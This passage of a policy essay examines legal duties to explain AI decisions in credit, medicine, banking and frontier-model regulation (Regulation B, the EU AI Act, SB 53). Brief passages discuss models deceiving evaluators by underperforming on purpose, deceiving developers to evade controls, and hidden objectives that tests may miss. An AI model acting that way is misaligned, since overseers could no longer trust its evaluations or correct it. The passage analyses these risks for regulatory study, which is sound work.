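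### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Under Regulation B, published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a lender that refuses credit must state its specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The official interpretation, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender must disclose every principal reason, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if she may not see why it matters. The interpretation sets no number of reasons but says that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

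The lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The applicant doesn't find out how much longer she would have needed to stay at her address, so she learns less than CK would from a good counterfactual.

The rule is strict in other respects. If an applicant passes the scoring system and an employee then refuses her, the lender must give reasons from the employee's review, even if the scoring system used the same factors. The lender also cannot simply pass on the key factors behind her credit score, because the law requires reasons for the refusal itself.

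The interpretation describes two acceptable ways to choose the principal reasons in a scoring system. Both select the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below an average, either for applicants who only just passed or for all applicants. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for income and 15 for her level of debt. Applicants who only just passed averaged 28 and 25, so she fell short by 8 points on income and 10 on debt. All applicants averaged 35 and 24, so she fell short of that average by 15 on income and 9 on debt. The main reason is therefore debt by the first method and income by the second, although both methods describe the scoring system correctly.

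The second method is closely related to Shapley values, which are used in modern explanations. If a system only adds up points, a factor's Shapley value is the applicant's points for that factor minus the average for all applicants, when all applicants are the baseline. In the example, these values are −15 for income and −9 for debt, the same shortfalls with a minus sign. SHAP extends this calculation to models in which factors interact, but such models don't give separate points for each factor, so the lender has no list of points to check the result against.

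In *Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB said that a lender cannot excuse itself by arguing that its technology is too complicated or opaque to understand. A note added that post hoc explanations only approximate a model, so lenders must be able to validate them, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. In *Circular 2023-03* (2023), the CFPB said that ticking reasons on the bureau's sample form is enough only if those reasons are specific and are the principal ones.

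The CFPB withdrew the 2022 circular on 12 May 2025, according to NCLC's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). The circular was the CFPB's most direct statement about opaque models, but its withdrawal did not change the rule it interpreted. A lender still fails to describe accurately what it scored if its explanation method names the wrong factors.

Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, reports that from 1 January 2027 banks in Colorado must disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers. They must also show customers all the data that the AI used to refuse a loan or a new account, and let them correct mistakes. According to PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), the state has now adopted rules that count loan servicing and debt collection as financial services. A customer can find a mistyped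 income in the data without any explanation of the model, but someone has to run the model again with the correct figure to learn whether the mistake changed the decision.

### Explanations for organisations and their staff

Other rules require explanations for the people who use a model. Article 13 of the AI Act requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough that the organisations deploying them can interpret the outputs and use them appropriately. Most of what the instructions must include is evidence about the system's performance, such as its accuracy and known limits, but they must also describe, where applicable, any features that help to explain its outputs.

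Under Article 14, the staff who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, guard against trusting it too readily, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "correctly interpret" its output, taking into account the interpretation tools available. Seth and Sankarapu point out that the article doesn't say how faithful an interpretation has to be or how to check it.

These articles do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety rules. One reason was the lack of technical standards. The law presumes that a developer who follows a published EU standard meets the requirements it covers, so the standards could determine what "correctly interpret" means in practice. According to European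 Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one standard, on quality management, and are still working on the rest.

How well people can oversee a system is limited by how well they notice its mistakes. In the study of hospital clinicians, heat maps showed the fault in biased models, but the clinicians' accuracy did not recover. A developer could supply a similar tool with a high-risk system and still leave users unable to correct the system's mistakes. Testing overseers on cases that the system gets wrong would give better evidence of effective oversight than showing that they have an explanation tool.

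The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates most AI that diagnoses disease as a medical device, and asks mainly for evidence that it is safe and effective. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommended that companies describe how they developed a model and how well it performs, including for relevant groups of patients. This is similar to the approach to drugs described earlier, except that many companies can bring a device to market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one, which does not always require a new trial.

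In 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must let clinicians "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. It also must not analyse medical images or signals, so a program that reads X-rays cannot qualify, but one that suggests treatments from a patient's records might. FDA guidance recommends giving clinicians a plain description of the method, the data behind it and the results of its validation studies.

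Under this exemption, a company can avoid FDA review partly by giving an explanation. The explanation partly replaces the review, because it is supposed to let a doctor catch bad advice. Relying on it is reasonable if the software cites a guideline that the doctor can look up. It is much less reasonable if the software gives a list of important inputs, since in most of the experiments described earlier, such lists didn't help people tell right advice from wrong.

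Bank supervisors, by contrast, want explanations to find out whether a bank understands the models it depends on. Under SR 11-7, US guidance from 2011, validating a model meant assessing whether its design was conceptually sound, monitoring it in use, and comparing its predictions with what happened. According to the guidance, a bank without full access to the code of a model it had bought might have to rely more on changing the inputs to see how the outputs responded, and on comparing the model with others.

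Canada's Guideline E-23 similarly calls for more scrutiny of riskier models, and it explicitly covers AI. A good test record is not enough to show that a model is conceptually sound. Validators also examine the choice of data, the assumptions and the reasons for the design, as the researchers on the pneumonia project did when they asked why asthma seemed to protect patients. Validators can do this without tracing the causal steps inside a network.

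### What frontier developers have to show

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that could cause large-scale harm to evaluate those models with state-of-the-art methods, including documented attempts to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to fine these developers since August 2026.

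A voluntary code of practice describes how developers can meet these duties. It asks them to reduce the chance that a model deceives its evaluators, for example by underperforming on purpose, but does not require evidence about the mechanism. Following the code gives developers less legal protection than following a harmonised standard would. European Parliament Research explains that only a standard creates a presumption of compliance, and that by October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested any for these models.

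California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, relies on disclosure. The largest developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, when they release a new frontier model, a summary of their risk assessments. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about those risks. They must also report certain incidents to the state, including when a model deceives its developer outside testing to evade controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law does not require developers to prove that a model has no tendency to deceive them in this way.

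Seth and Sankarapu read these laws as requiring more. For each of 21 laws, guidelines and other instruments, they compared the access to a model needed to produce the evidence it calls for with the access that independent evaluators usually get. They judged that researchers could close the gap for Article 55 by arranging deeper access, but that no widely available arrangement could close it for SB 53. Of the seven cases they discuss in detail, they rated Singapore's testing framework best, because outsiders can already check many of its narrower claims.

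However, their own table lists only behavioural evidence and documents as acceptable under SB 53. They derive the need for internal evidence from their view, discussed in the previous section, that tests cannot rule out a hidden objective. Even if that view is right, it does not follow that the law requires such evidence. SB 53 requires developers to assess risks and describe their assessments truthfully, which they can do while admitting that they cannot rule out a hidden objective.

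Seth and Sankarapu also object that SB 53 dropped the stronger checks in SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed. Those checks included safety determinations by third parties and a way to shut models down. They say civil penalties were dropped too, but SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for a violation. Their point about third parties is stronger, because a company that describes its own assessment truthfully may still have carried it out badly, and the public has no easy way to find out.

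Outside auditors could help, depending on what they examine. An audit of internal controls can establish whether a company followed its procedures, but not whether those procedures would detect a dangerous model.

### Whether post hoc explanations are good enough

Lenders and other companies can often explain an opaque model only post hoc. In 2022 the computer scientist Sebastian Bordt, the legal scholar Michèle Finck and two colleagues argued that such explanations cannot achieve the law's aims. Their main reason is that the company and the person affected by its decision usually have opposing interests. Post hoc methods can give different explanations of the same decision, depending on the settings, so the company can choose the one that suits it.

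In the credit example, a lender that would rather talk about income than debt can pick the comparison that puts income first, without saying anything false. Regulation B limits this freedom by requiring the lender to disclose all the principal reasons. With an opaque model, though, the choice of explanation method may also affect which factors count as principal. A lender that wants to hide discrimination can go further and build a model that misleads the explanation method, as Slack and colleagues demonstrated.

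Seth and Sankarapu make a similar complaint about Article 14. They say a saliency map technically satisfies a permissive reading of "correctly interpret" but gives no grounds for believing that the overseer knows what the model computed. They are right about saliency maps, but courts need not accept the permissive reading, because an overseer who believes an unfaithful map has not interpreted the output correctly. The Court of Justice has already read a similar requirement into the GDPR. The GDPR's text requires only meaningful information about the logic, but the court required companies to explain the procedure they "actually applied".

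Some critics would give up on such explanations altogether; Afroogh and colleagues, for example, prefer certified performance. Certificates might suit a hospital or a bank supervisor, but they would not satisfy the GDPR, because CK could not learn from a certificate of the system's average accuracy which of her data had affected the result or whether any of it was wrong.

Defenders of post hoc explanations reply that people need reasons to contest a decision, not a description of the mechanism. The legal scholar Sandra Wachter, the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt and the computer scientist Chris Russell argued in 2017 that counterfactuals can give people such reasons without revealing the model's internal workings. The Court of Justice's judgment supports them. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that the explanation must enable the person to "understand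 and challenge the automated decision". An applicant who learns that she would have got the loan with a different employment date can dispute the date, whereas knowing which neurons were active would not help her do so.

This reply is convincing for counterfactuals, because anyone with access to the model can check them exactly. It is less convincing for SHAP values, which Bilodeau and colleagues proved may not reveal whether raising an input would raise or lower the output. An applicant needs to know this to decide what to change. The reply is weakest for reasons written by a language model, because those reasons can look like an official's while omitting a factor that changed the decision.

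A true explanation can also fail to reveal grounds for complaint. In the study by Arcuschin and colleagues, the loan model favoured minority religions only slightly on average. Changing the stated religion would probably not have changed the decision for most applicants, so a truthful counterfactual about one application would usually not have revealed this bias. The researchers found it only by comparing decisions on many applications. Applicants with a right only to their own explanation cannot make that comparison, but a regulator or the company can.

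The European Union's amending regulation has made such comparisons easier. It lets developers and users of AI process sensitive personal data, such as religion or ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The Act previously allowed this only for developers of high-risk systems. Among other safeguards, companies must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or no longer have a right to keep it. The new rule doesn't give refused applicants a right to see the results.

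The argument about contesting decisions is also of little use under Article 55 or SB 53. A person who worries that a frontier model has a hidden objective has no individual decision to dispute, and a list of reasons for one output would not show whether the model has such an objective. These laws accept tests and written assessments because developers can produce them now, whether or not they are enough to show that a model is safe.

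A court can test an explanation of a decision about an individual, as well as judge whether it sounds reasonable. In CK's case, a judge with access to the scoring system could enter her data, confirm that the system returns the score that led to her refusal, and then change one fact at a time. If the company had told her that a different address would have made no difference, the judge could check that in minutes.
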